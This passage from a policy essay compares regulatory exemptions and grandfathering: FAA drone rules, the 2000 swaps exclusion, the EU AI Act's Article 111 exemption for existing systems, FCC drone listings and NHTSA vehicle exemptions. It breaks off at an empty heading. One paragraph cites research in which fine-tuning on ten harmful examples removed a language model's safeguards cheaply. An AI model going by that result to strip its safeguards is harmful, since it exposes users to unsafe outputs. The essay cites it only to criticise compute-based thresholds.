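In this opinion, Garland also explained that the problem with the registration rule in the first case was that it applied to *all* model aircraft, including those that met the conditions. In August 2017 the court had refused to hold the FAA in contempt for continuing to require registration from hobbyists who didn't meet them. Many people who bought a drone for Christmas in 2015 had probably never joined a model aircraft club or followed its programme, so the FAA could perhaps have lawfully required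 many of them to register from the start. Some of the delay may therefore be the agency's own fault. A narrower rule would have been awkward to enforce, though, because nobody who finds a crashed drone can tell whether its owner followed a club's guidelines.

### What the replacement text gave back

The 2018 law replaced section 336 with 49 U.S.C. 44809, *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*. The new section still gives hobbyists relief by letting them fly small drones without FAA certification, but it has more conditions, now eight. Hobbyists must register their drones, pass a safety test, get permission before flying in controlled airspace near airports and generally stay below 400 feet elsewhere. The community organisation must develop its safety guidelines in coordination with the FAA.

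Subsection (f) makes the biggest change. It leaves the FAA free to make general drone rules that also bind hobbyists, on four subjects:

- the limits on how and where people fly
- registration and marking
- remote identification
- other standards for the safety and security of the airspace

The last item matters most because it covers dangers that Congress did not foresee. The new section also keeps the old enforcement power against dangerous flying. Hobbyists still have some protection because subsection (d) makes clear that the section does not expand the FAA's power to require permission before a flight.

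Section 333's successor, 49 U.S.C. 44807, works quite differently from the old bar. It lets the FAA exempt drones case by case until a set date, which Congress has moved four times, from September 2023 to September 2033. If the power lapses, existing exemptions continue for three years after their own end dates unless the FAA finds a safety risk. A firm with an exemption can therefore plan several years ahead, though the FAA can still amend or cancel the exemption because of unsafe conditions.

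### Swaps, 2000 to 2010

In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, exempted most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from existing futures rules. A *swap* is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate. In a *credit default swap*, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a borrower defaults, much like insurance on a loan. American law generally required futures contracts to trade on exchanges, and it was unclear whether swaps counted as futures. If a court decided that they did, many private contracts could turn out to be unenforceable. The exemption removed much of this doubt, but it only gave relief from existing rules, and the CFTC could change it.

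In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked in a published paper whether swaps needed more oversight. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) all objected, and in October Congress stopped the CFTC from making new swap rules for about six months.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, enacted on 21 December 2000, went much further. It removed most swaps between large parties from CFTC oversight and overrode state gambling laws that might have voided them. It also barred the SEC from requiring reports or records on swaps tied to securities, even as a precaution against fraud. The SEC could still sue over fraud after it happened, much as the FAA could pursue a dangerous flight but couldn't require registration. In September 2008 the SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, told the Senate that no regulator had authority to require even minimal disclosure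 in the market for credit default swaps.

The Bank for International Settlements uses figures from central banks to measure the worldwide market for derivatives traded off exchanges, most of which are swaps. *Notional value* is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is far larger than the amount they could lose. *Gross market value* is the cost of replacing every contract at current prices.

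| Date | Notional value | Gross market value |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000, when Congress passed the exclusion | $95 trillion | $3 trillion |
| June 2008, before the worst of the crisis | $673 trillion | $20 trillion |
| June 2010, just before Congress ended the exclusion | $583 trillion | $25 trillion |

Congress ended most of the exclusion in the Dodd-Frank Act, enacted on 21 July 2010, nine years and seven months after the bar. The new rules then took years to take effect. The CFTC's first requirement to pass swaps through a central clearing house, which stands between the parties in case one fails, began in March 2013. Dealers in swaps tied to securities did not have to register with the SEC until late 2021.

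### Did the exclusion help cause the 2008 crisis?

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis" in its 2011 report. Its main example was the insurer AIG, which had sold about $79 billion of credit default swaps on bundles of debt, many of them backed by risky mortgages. AIG had not set aside enough money to cover the swaps. When its trading partners demanded collateral in 2008, it couldn't pay, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

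Courts traditionally refused to enforce bets on prices unless one party was hedging a real risk. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), the legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 removed what remained of that rule, which allowed speculation in swaps to grow until it brought down AIG and others.

Peter Wallison, who dissented from the commission's report, replied that its long investigation had found no evidence that credit default swaps spread the crisis from firm to firm, and that AIG was an outlier. He blamed government housing policy. The economist René Stulz, in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (2010), concluded that the swaps did not cause the crisis and that their market worked well for much of the crisis's first year. Bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses even without swaps.

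The size figures don't show how much the exclusion contributed to the crisis, because they cover the whole world and most of the total was in interest-rate contracts, which were not the source of the trouble. It is also unclear whether regulators would have used the power if they had kept it. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury opposed new rules in 1998, and the CFTC's own 1993 exemption might well have continued. AIG also had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the commission criticised for failing to see the risk in AIG's swaps. The exclusion probably did not cause the crisis on its own. It plausibly made AIG's collapse more likely, but that is unproven. There is better evidence that it kept regulators from seeing the risk, since they could not require dealers to report who owed what to whom.

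### Testing the case for bars

Supporters of bars on future rules usually argue that investors need to know the rules won't change after they have spent their money, and that agencies may rush out bad rules in response to a few alarming stories.

Legal uncertainty was a real problem in the swaps market because traders feared that courts would refuse to enforce their contracts. Congress could have fixed this by declaring the contracts valid, which is relief from existing law. Forbidding the SEC to collect records did not make swaps more enforceable.

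The commercial drone market, which had no bar on future rules, grew faster than the recreational market. The FAA estimated the commercial fleet at 110,604 drones in 2017 and 277,386 in 2018, after the 2016 rule had let businesses fly without individual exemptions. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 453,635 commercial and 371,334 recreational registrations as of November 2025. The comparison is rough because businesses and hobbyists buy drones for different reasons, but a clear rule seems to have given commercial operators enough certainty to expand. Despite the bar, hobbyists faced a registration requirement that was imposed, lifted and reinstated within two years.

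The drone case gives more support to the worry that agencies act hastily. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period before its registration rule took effect. Critics pointed to an analysis by the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American hobby organisation, which found that only 27 of 764 drone reports described a near mid-air collision. Some doubted that registration would stop reckless flyers.

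But a bar blocks careful rules as well as hasty ones, and Congress itself restored this rule within seven months. American courts can already strike down a hasty rule if the agency had no good reason to skip public comment or can't justify its decision. In 2018 Taylor made five arguments that the FAA hadn't justified its decision, but he lost because the court found that the agency had explained its choices.

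In 1998 the CFTC had published questions but proposed no rules. The fear was that the questions alone would cast doubt on existing contracts, and Congress could have removed that doubt by confirming that the contracts were valid.

A drafter who still wants a bar can limit it to the particular rule that firms fear. In the robot example, suppose makers worry that the regulator will demand a licence for every home that uses a robot. The legislature could forbid licensing until 2035 and state that the regulator may still require registration and accident reports and set safety rules for how people use the robots. Makers would know that homes would not need licences for several years, and the regulator could require a carer in the room as soon as the 2031 update made one necessary.

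## Defining an existing product when products keep changing

Anyone can tell a 2029 lifting robot from a 2030 one by looking for the second brake, but software is harder to date. By 2031 the maker may have updated its 2029 robots thirty times, including one update that lets them lift with no carer in the room. If a clause exempts "robots in use before 1 January 2030", lawyers can argue either way about whether an updated robot is still the same robot that was in use before that date.

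The drafter needs to specify whether the exemption protects a single unit, a model or everything a firm makes, and which changes to a product end that protection.

### A unit, a model or a firm

An exemption for individual units covers only the 10,000 robots already in homes on the cut-off date. An exemption for the model also covers every later copy of the same design. At 500 a month, 40,000 robots would be exempt by the start of 2035, and the number would keep growing while the design stayed in production. An exemption for the firm would also cover its future designs, so it would never have to fit the second brake required of a new competitor.

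Hardware units are easy to identify because each robot has a serial number. Software that runs on its maker's own servers has no such units, because a customer who signs up after the cut-off date gets a login to the same program that older customers use. For this software, the drafter can exempt either a version of the program or the contracts signed before that date. Exempting old contracts puts customers of the same program under different rules, and the firm will usually find it easier to treat them all alike.

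Recent EU and US rules take opposite approaches to changes in exempt products. The EU's AI Act lets a firm change an old system, but a big enough change ends the exemption. An American listing of foreign-made drones lets a firm keep selling an old model but requires special permission to change it.

### What Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts

The AI Act's main obligations fall on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety parts of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the developer, must test and document it, check its data for bias and complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the rules.

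Article 111 covers products already on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together.

| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until "significant changes in their designs" |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | The same |
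| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |
| AI parts of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

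Only high-risk systems sold to private firms have an exemption with no end date. A bank or a retailer can keep running an old system until someone significantly changes it.

None of these exemptions covers the practices that Article 5 bans. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026 for both old and new systems.

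The exemption covers a system's users as well as its maker, because Article 111 exempts *operators*, a term that includes organisations that use AI at work. An employer with an exempt hiring system is free of the act's duties to have a competent person oversee it and to tell applicants that it is helping to decide about them. The system's provider does not have to report serious incidents. Telling an applicant about the software costs the same whether the software is old or new, so Shavell's defence of grandfathering, which rests on the cost of replacing durable equipment, does not support this part of the exemption. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but regulators will get fewer reports about old systems than about new ones.

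### How postponing the rules enlarged the exempt group

The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment replaced that fixed date with the date on which the high-risk chapter starts to apply, which it also postponed. Each month of delay therefore adds that month's new systems to the exempt group.

For Annex III uses, the start date and the cut-off date both moved by 16 months. For Annex I products, the start date moved by one year and the cut-off date by two. Their rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, a year after the old cut-off date, so a system first sold between those dates would have had to comply.

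Suppose a vendor first sells a hiring system on 1 September 2026 and then sells 50 copies a month. Under the old wording, the vendor would have missed the cut-off date and had to make every copy comply. Under the new wording, the 750 copies it sells before 2 December 2027 are exempt. If the exemption also covers later copies of the same system, another 1,800 will be exempt by December 2030.

The delay had the opposite effect on systems for public authorities, because their deadline of 2 August 2030 didn't change. It shortened the exemption for these authorities' old Annex III systems from four years to two years and eight months. When a legislature postpones a start date for reasons unrelated to the exemption, a fixed end date limits how much the exemption grows.

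The new wording of Article 111 is also unclear because it refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and parts of that chapter apply from different dates. The part on the bodies that certify AI systems, for example, has applied since August 2025. The sensible reading is that the date means 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Writing those two dates into the article would have removed the doubt.

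### Whether later copies are exempt

EU product law normally looks at each item separately. Under the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, a new copy of an old design must meet the rules in force when the firm sells it. On that approach, a copy sold on 3 December 2027 would have to comply.

Recital 39 of the amending regulation takes the other approach. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that explain its purpose. Under Recital 39, a firm that lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit in the EU before the cut-off date may keep selling others of "the same type and model" with no extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

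A vendor that finishes a system and sells one copy in November 2027 can therefore sell thousands more under the exemption in 2028 and 2029. That gives software firms a stronger reason to rush than the robot maker had, because the maker had to build each extra robot before the deadline.

The rule also depends on the recital, because the article refers only to "systems" that firms placed on the market before the date. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital can't override an article, but this article is ambiguous, so a court would probably follow the recital. Still, a rule that may decide the status of most high-risk systems sold in 2028 should be in the article.

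### A CV-screening system, sold twice and retrained

Suppose a vendor sells a system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, which is a hiring use under Annex III. It sells the first copy to a retailer in November 2027.

| Date | Event | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2027 | The retailer buys the system | No, because they haven't started |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start | Not to the retailer's copy |
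| 3 December 2027 | A bank buys the same system | No, under recital 39 |
| 3 December 2027 | An insurer buys a version with a significantly different design | Yes, in full |
| 1 November 2028 | The vendor retrains the retailer's copy on newer applications | Only if the retraining is a significant change |

If the retailer were a city council, the system would have to comply by 2 August 2030, provided the vendor intended it for public authorities. It is not entirely clear whether this condition covers a product that the vendor sells to any employer and a council happens to buy. A test based on who uses the system would be easier to apply.

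Suppose the vendor retrains the system in November 2028 because job titles and qualifications have changed. If it still reads the same documents, gives the same kind of ranking and performs much as before, the exemption probably survives. If the new version also scores recorded interviews, the exemption almost certainly ends, because the system now takes in different material and does a different job.

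Many updates will fall between these. Suppose the old version shortlisted women at 70% of the rate for men with similar qualifications, and retraining raises that to 95%. The design on paper may be identical, but the system makes noticeably different decisions. Recital 39 requires the provider to comply in full after a significant change in design, including with the conformity assessment, and makes no exception for improvements.

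Only the retrained copies lose the exemption. If the bank keeps the 2027 version, its copy remains exempt, and the vendor could in principle keep selling that version. If both customers use one program on the vendor's servers, retraining it ends the exemption for both. A retailer that retrains its own copy may also take over the provider's duties, because the act generally treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

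### What counts as a significant change

Article 111 does not define "significant changes", but a recital in the original 2024 act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to *substantial modification*. The act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

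That definition works well for a system that has been through the process, because its provider can list expected updates and assess them in advance. Those updates, such as quarterly retraining within stated limits on accuracy and bias, then don't count as modifications.

The EU AI Act's definition of substantial modification fits exempt systems badly. The vendor of an exempt CV-screening system, for example, never did a conformity assessment in which it could have planned for later changes. Because the system never had to meet the act's requirements, it is also hard to judge whether retraining has affected its compliance. Under a strict reading, almost any update that affects accuracy or bias could end the exemption, while under a loose one, an update would not end it if the system stayed at least as close to meeting the requirements as before. The European Commission must issue guidelines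 on substantial modification, and their treatment of systems that were never assessed will matter a good deal.

As early as 2021, the EU's data protection authorities complained that the first draft of the act left the threshold for a significant change unclear.

A drafter can avoid part of this problem by asking firms for a *baseline*, a record of the product on the cut-off date. For the CV-screening system, this could be the version number, a description of the training data and the results of a few standard tests. An authority could compare any later version with this record. Without a baseline, a vendor that makes ten small changes can present each as minor compared with the previous version, although the tenth version has little in common with the one that earned the exemption. Article 111 does not require a baseline, and the authorities will not even have a list of exempt systems.

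### When a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one

The act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. These models change constantly, and firms other than the original developer often make the changes. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that deal with this mainly by counting training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

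If another company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁴. A law firm that fine-tunes it on its own documents with 10²¹ operations is far below the cutoff, at about 0.03% of the original compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses one third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models in the act's *systemic risk* class, which covers the most capable models, and 10²³ for others. A company that exceeds the cutoff has obligations only for its modification, such as documenting the new training data.

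The rule is much looser for the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life. So a developer that released a model in June 2025 and improved it throughout 2026 from the same initial run can argue that it still has an old model. This matters less than for a high-risk system. All old models must comply by 2 August 2027, so a mistake about what counts as old lasts two years at most.

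A compute fraction is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A modification like that would use far less than one third of the original model's training compute. The fraction is a reasonable way to decide who should write a model's documentation, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a modified model keeps an exemption from safety rules.

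The guidelines also limit what developers of old models have to do. They need not retrain a model or make it unlearn material where this is impossible, or reconstruct records of training data at disproportionate cost, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. This resembles Shavell's advice to soften a new standard for those who acted before it.

### The argument over the exemption

The reasons for postponing the high-risk rules are mostly practical. The standards meant to tell firms how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. The European Union gives both reasons in the recitals, along with a compliance burden "heavier than expected". In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for more than this, calling for a two-year pause.

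The European Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start of the rules to the Commission's own finding that standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a backstop. This was the kind of discretionary sunrise clause that Ranchordás warns about. Parliament and the member states chose the fixed dates instead, so firms know when the rules begin.

The 2024 act justified exempting old systems on the grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for existing users. A hospital shouldn't have to switch off a working triage tool because its maker has gone out of business and can't complete the paperwork. A vendor can't easily reconstruct how it chose its training data five years ago. European firms that have sold systems for years also have more old products to fix than newcomers do.

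In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Civil society groups had earlier criticized the long exemption for the EU's migration and border databases, which hold data on people with little power to object.

The practical reasons justify a delay much better than they justify a permanent exemption. Late standards are a reason to give firms more time after the standards arrive, but not to let firms ignore them permanently. Legislators accepted this for public authorities, which must comply by 2030, although councils and hospitals don't replace software much faster than banks do. Perhaps they thought citizens face more risk when the state makes the decision. But an applicant whom a bank's software wrongly rejects loses a job just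 as a council applicant does, so it is hard to see why only the council's system has a deadline.

How much this matters depends on how often vendors significantly change their products. If hiring software has a major redesign every two years, most exempt systems will be gone by 2030 even without a deadline. If the exemption leads vendors to put off redesigns, exempt systems will last longer. The cut-off date is still a year away, so nobody can measure this yet.

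### The American listing of foreign-made drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve almost every device that emits radio signals before anyone can sell it in the United States. It cannot approve equipment on its *Covered List*, which national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. The list used to cover equipment from particular makers, such as Huawei. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, the first time it had listed a whole category by place of production.

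People who already own foreign-made drones can keep flying them. Firms can also keep importing and selling models that the FCC approved before the listing, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) points out that any new model or variant needs new approval, which it generally can't get. As in the EU, the exemption covers every unit of an existing model, including those made later.

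The FCC normally lets a maker alter an approved device without restarting the approval process, through what it calls *permissive changes*. A Class I change doesn't worsen the radio performance that the maker reported, and generally needs no filing. A Class II change worsens it within legal limits, and the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC to accept them. In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing either kind for equipment on the Covered List. Two months later it added every foreign-made drone to the list, so the rule also blocked security patches for models the FCC had already approved.

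The FCC began to fix this on 21 January 2026 with a temporary waiver, which it has since extended. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) sets out the current terms for updates. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) gives the later date for exempt drones.

| Measure | First end date | Current end date |
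|---|---|---|
| Exemption for drones on a US military list of vetted models | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Exemption for drones that count as American products under federal purchasing rules | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Waiver for Class I software updates to approved drones | 1 January 2027 | At least 1 January 2029 |
| Waiver for Class II software updates to approved drones | At least 1 January 2029 | The same |
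| Removal of toy drones from the list, June 2026 | None | None |

Makers of other foreign drones can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval, but they must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States.

The first waiver's end date, 1 January 2027, had little to do with software; the FCC called it "convenient" because another exemption ended that day. Owners need security patches for as long as their drones fly, and someone who buys a drone in December 2028 can count on them for only a few weeks. The FCC has proposed making the waiver permanent, but the permanent rules were still pending in late October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, a review by the law firm Wiley.

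The FCC has also become faster at waiving its ban on updates. Approved foreign-made drones went about a month without a waiver. When the FCC listed foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026, it issued a waiver the same day, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The FCC still blocks hardware changes unless it grants an individual waiver. A maker that can no longer buy a chip may therefore have to stop selling an approved model, even if the replacement chip is safer. The FCC gave AT&T a waiver that lets its suppliers replace memory modules and circuit-board materials in approved routers until 15 May 2027. In October 2026 it granted the first waiver for a robot.

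Firms can also lose the right to keep selling approved models. Since October 2025 the FCC has had a procedure for ending sales of an approved model while letting owners keep it. In June 2026 it used the procedure on equipment added to the Covered List by 2024, and gave firms ten days from official publication to comply. It said a longer delay would lead importers to rush shipments in, as announcing a cut-off date early does. In July it proposed the same treatment for drones, drone components and video surveillance equipment from nine named companies, and for any foreign-made drones it calls "military-grade", including those that weigh 55 pounds or more or carry thermal cameras.

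### How the two laws affect safety fixes

| Change to an old product | EU high-risk system | Foreign-made drone approved before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Allowed, and the exemption should survive | Allowed under the waiver, otherwise blocked |
| Retraining that makes it safer | Allowed, but may end the exemption | Probably allowed under the waiver |
| Software that adds a new ability | Allowed, but likely to end the exemption | Not clearly within the waiver |
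| Replacement of a part that is no longer available | Allowed, and the exemption should survive if the design is otherwise the same | Blocked without an individual waiver |

Under the EU law, a vendor can make any lawful change if it is willing to pay for compliance. Suppose compliance would cost the CV-screening vendor €200,000, and a less biased version would bring in €50,000 of extra business. The vendor will keep the old version, or look for an update small enough not to end the exemption. It may also save its improvements for one large release, since compliance costs the same for ten significant changes as for one. Owners of old American power plants had a similar reason to put off major upgrades.

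The cost isn't always a deterrent. For most Annex III uses, the provider does its own conformity assessment, and many large customers will probably ask for a compliant system anyway. A vendor that expects to redesign its product in 2028 may find it cheaper to comply from the start.

Under the American rule, a maker can't spend its way out of the restrictions unless it gets a conditional approval and promises to move production. The rule bars it from improving its drones much, rather than merely discouraging it. Shops will probably go on selling 2025 designs for years while newer ones, with better collision avoidance for example, stay off the market. That may be acceptable if the aim is to drive foreign makers out, and American firms will supply some of the lost improvements.

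The waiver is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the listing. The security agencies cited supply-chain weaknesses and cybersecurity risks, and a software update from a distrusted maker is an obvious way to exploit either. Blocking updates leaves known security holes in drones that people already fly, but allowing them preserves the maker's access to those drones. The FCC judged unpatched drones to be the worse problem, which seems right for ordinary consumers but could be wrong for drones that inspect power stations.

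### A definition for the lifting robot

Both laws show the value of treating safety fixes separately from new abilities. For the robots, the clause could read:

> A robot in use before 1 January 2030 need not have a second brake. The exemption applies to the individual robot and ends when an update lets the robot do something its maker did not offer on that date. An update that only corrects a fault or improves safety does not end the exemption. The regulator shall compare each update with the software in use on 31 December 2029.

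The 2031 update would end the exemption for every robot that received it, because no maker offered lifting without a carer in 2029. The maker could fit second brakes before sending the update, or leave the old robots on their old software. It could still send those robots a fix for a slipping grip without affecting the exemption or needing a waiver.

Makers will be tempted to combine fault corrections and new abilities in one update and call it a safety release. The clause already excludes such an update, since it doesn't *only* correct a fault. Other cases will be harder to judge, such as an update that raises the weight limit from 100 to 130 kilograms, which adds an ability although the maker may describe it as better control of the motors. The regulator could offer to rule on a planned update within 30 days, and require the maker to deposit a copy of the 2029 software for comparison with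 the new version.

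## Limiting numbers as well as time: automated vehicles

An exemption can define precisely which robots it covers without limiting how many the maker sells. Under the two-year exemption for lifting robots, 12,000 more machines without a second brake reach people's homes before the rule applies. With a limit of 1,000 a year, the number would be 2,000. This kind of limit, called a *unit cap*, keeps exposure low while the regulator finds out whether the product is safe, even if the regulator works slowly. The drawback is that fewer products in use also produce evidence more slowly. American vehicle law has long combined a cap with a time limit, and cars without steering wheels are now a test of that combination.

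### How the American exemption works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as compliant, without advance approval, and generally may not sell any that do not comply. Congress lets NHTSA grant exemptions on four grounds, which NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out.

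| Ground | What the firm must show | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship, and the firm has tried in good faith to comply | The firm built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | An exemption would make it easier to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
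| Low-emission vehicle | An exemption would make the vehicle easier to develop or test without unreasonably lowering safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Equal overall safety | The standard prevents the firm from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. It publishes each application, takes public comments and gives reasons for its decision.

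*49 USC 30113* caps American sales under each exemption at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, so three exempt firms could together add 7,500 vehicles a year. The cap doesn't limit how many exempt vehicles a firm has on the road, because the two-year term covers manufacturing and the vehicles can stay in use until they wear out. A firm that renewed twice could have 15,000 exempt vehicles after six years. Each renewal goes through the same process as the original application, but if the firm applies at least 60 days before its exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

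The cap and the terms did not change in 2025 or 2026, but NHTSA changed which vehicles an exemption can cover. eCFR's *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* gives the older text, which limited an exemption to vehicles built on or after its start date. NHTSA adopted that limit in 1974 so that an exemption would not excuse vehicles a firm had already built illegally. On 31 July 2026, the agency issued an interim rule that lets it include earlier vehicles at its discretion. A firm with a test fleet no longer has to replace it before charging for rides, but firms have more reason to build vehicles before they have permission to sell them.

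NHTSA has also begun to attach *operational authorizations* to exemptions. These set conditions on where and how the vehicles run, and NHTSA can update them by public letter as the technology develops. The conditions affect exposure because a fleet confined to a few districts of one city encounters fewer people than the same fleet spread across ten states. The public can comment on the original application but may have no formal say when NHTSA later adds a city by letter.

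### What became of the applications

| Vehicle | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GM's Cruise AV, a car without a steering wheel | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Nuro's R2, a small delivery vehicle with no seats | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years |
| GM's Cruise Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel | February 2022 | GM withdrew it in October 2024 |
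| Zoox's robotaxi | 22 August 2025 | NHTSA granted it from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Robomart's low-speed vehicle | By July 2026 | NHTSA was still reviewing it at the end of July 2026 |
| Tesla's Cybercab | None | Tesla certified it as compliant, and NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026 |

NHTSA refused none of these applications, but GM waited more than two and a half years for an answer on the Origin. By then GM had stopped work on the vehicle, and the Cruise business had lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Nuro's case was easier because its vehicle carried no people and could not exceed 25 miles per hour, and because NHTSA used the low-emission ground, which allows some loss of safety if it isn't unreasonable. Nuro built only a small fraction of the 5,000 vehicles it was allowed.

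Zoox, which Amazon owns, asked for relief from parts of eight standards. Some concern equipment for a human driver, such as the brake pedal, mirrors and windscreen wipers, and others concern protecting passengers in a crash. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) shows that the company relied on the equal-safety ground, which NHTSA (2026) accepted just over eleven months after Zoox applied. Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August.

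Zoox had first tried to do without an exemption. According to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025), it certified its robotaxi as compliant in July 2022. An NHTSA inspection report listed several apparent violations in December 2024, and Zoox then applied for an exemption.

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it put the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. It told NHTSA that the car meets every applicable standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles, which will examine whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable. One standard requires that the driver's foot work the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla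 21 requests for information and that Tesla marked its whole reply confidential.

If Tesla's reading holds, the Cybercab needs no exemption, so it has no unit cap, end date or round of public comment. NHTSA took 29 months from Zoox's certification to its report of apparent violations. At the same pace it would reach that point with Tesla in early 2029, and nothing in the exemption law would limit production in the meantime. A unit cap works only if firms can't easily avoid the exemption it comes with, and a firm planning to build tens of thousands of cars a year has a strong reason to try to avoid it.

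In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*), and it plans similar changes to other standards. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* notes that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. Dropping a brake pedal that nobody would use is sensible, but the cap on vehicle numbers would disappear along with the requirement, however the capped fleets had performed by then. NHTSA is also funding a three-year project towards the first performance standards for automated driving, but that project may well finish after the cap is gone. In that case, a firm could for a time sell any number of driverless cars without a federal test of how well they drive.

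### A testing exemption for established carmakers

In December 2015 Congress created a much looser exemption for testing, in section 30112(b)(10). A qualifying manufacturer can put non-compliant vehicles on public roads to test or evaluate them if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. The manufacturer doesn't need NHTSA's approval, and the law sets no cap on the number of vehicles and no end date.

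To qualify, a manufacturer must have certified vehicles as compliant and sold them in the United States before 4 December 2015. It must also have filed identification details with NHTSA and, if foreign, named an agent to receive legal papers. GM, Ford and Tesla meet the date condition, but Zoox had sold no cars by then and Nuro had not been founded.

This exemption is for a firm, the broadest of the three kinds, and no newcomer can ever meet its cut-off date. It makes some sense to trust companies that know the standards and have assets to lose, but a newcomer could show the same things by certifying a compliant vehicle and filing its details today, so the date does little except protect the firms that were already there. Meeting the date is also no evidence of skill in automated driving, in which the established carmakers of 2015 had no obvious lead.

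In 2025 NHTSA opened another route for newcomers by extending its programme for demonstrating imported non-compliant vehicles to those built in the United States. Zoox became the first American company to use it that August. The terms are tighter than those for established carmakers, because Zoox had to apply and NHTSA's permission covers only vehicles on an attached list. A 2017 House bill would have opened the 2015 exemption to newer firms, but it never became law.

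The separation between testing and selling has also become less strict. In October 2021 a manufacturer's lawyer asked whether an exemption for commercial vehicles could cover identical ones that the manufacturer was already testing. NHTSA replied in May 2022 that this seemed logical, despite the promise not to sell them, but that its own regulation did not allow it. The July 2026 rule removed that restriction. An established carmaker can now build a test fleet of any size and ask NHTSA for permission to carry paying passengers in it.

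### The European limits

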